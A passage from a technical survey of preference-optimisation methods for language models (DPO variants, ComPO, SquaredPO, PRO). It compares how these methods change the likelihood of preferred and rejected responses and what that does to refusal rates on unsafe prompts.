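| Training | Refusals, training prompts | Refusals, test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with the modified optimiser | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO on pairs filtered by CHES score | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Both changes | 93.2% | 87.7% |

Plain DPO did far less damage here than in the run by Razin and colleagues, where refusals on the training prompts fell to 54.8%, so the remedies had less to fix. On about 65 test prompts, the optimiser alone produced roughly three more refusals than DPO. The combination produced about 11 more, which is more convincing.

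### Changing the data or the earlier stage

Filtering by CHES score removes pairs whose responses the model represents similarly, along with any information they contain. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* keeps a related group, pairs whose two responses have similar likelihoods under the reference model, but does not apply a margin loss to them. Its method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the output layer, checks whether each one made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the yes-or-no results into one update. A change that makes both responses less likely fails this check even if the margin grows. The drawback is that every update requires many evaluations of the model. ComPO improved on existing methods for models from five families, including in comparisons that correct for length.

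Before DPO, Ren and Sutherland run the SFT on both responses described earlier. This weakens squeezing by making the rejected response likely before DPO pushes it down. According to one AI judge, their model's win rate against one that had the usual SFT before DPO rose from 0.47 before DPO to 0.69 after four epochs.

In the Pythia-410M comparison above, the preferred response still lost 12.2 units under this method, slightly more than under plain DPO. Unrelated responses lost less, as expected if squeezing became weaker. The two results are compatible because likely responses can still have overlapping score vectors, and the better answers need not be the recorded ones. If the rejected responses in safety data comply with harmful requests, the method first trains the model to write those responses.

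### What the guarantees leave open

Most of the results above about the preferred response's probability concern either a perfect optimum or a single small training step. PRO's result and SquaredPO's second condition describe optima, which real training may never reach. The results for DPO-Shift, reward calibration and the modified optimiser describe one step, and later steps on other pairs can undo its effect. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* analyses the convergence of ComPO over many updates, and Lan and colleagues do the same for MaPPO. But convergence means that training approaches a point where its objective stops improving, and the preferred response need not be likely at that point.

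Even a complete guarantee for the preferred response would say little about the others. Yuan's model kept its preferred responses almost exactly as likely as before, yet its accuracy fell by 30 points on a task outside the preference pairs. The earlier example of an unsafe prompt shows how this can affect safety. Suppose training pushes down the second refusal while the first, preferred one keeps its probability of 0.30:

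| | First refusal (preferred) | Second refusal (rejected) | Other refusals | Compliance | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Outcome C | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Outcome D | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 56% |

The SFT term, DPO-Positive, DPO-Shift, the density-ratio losses and SquaredPO all give outcomes C and D the same loss, because they depend only on the two responses in the pair. PRO does too, because its hyper response has a probability of 0.69 in both outcomes. The full regulariser behind PRO would limit compliance to 27%, because at its optimum other refusals and compliance must grow by the same factor, and the preferred response by a larger one. Grouping other refusals and compliance into one hyper response makes the method computationally practical but removes that limit.
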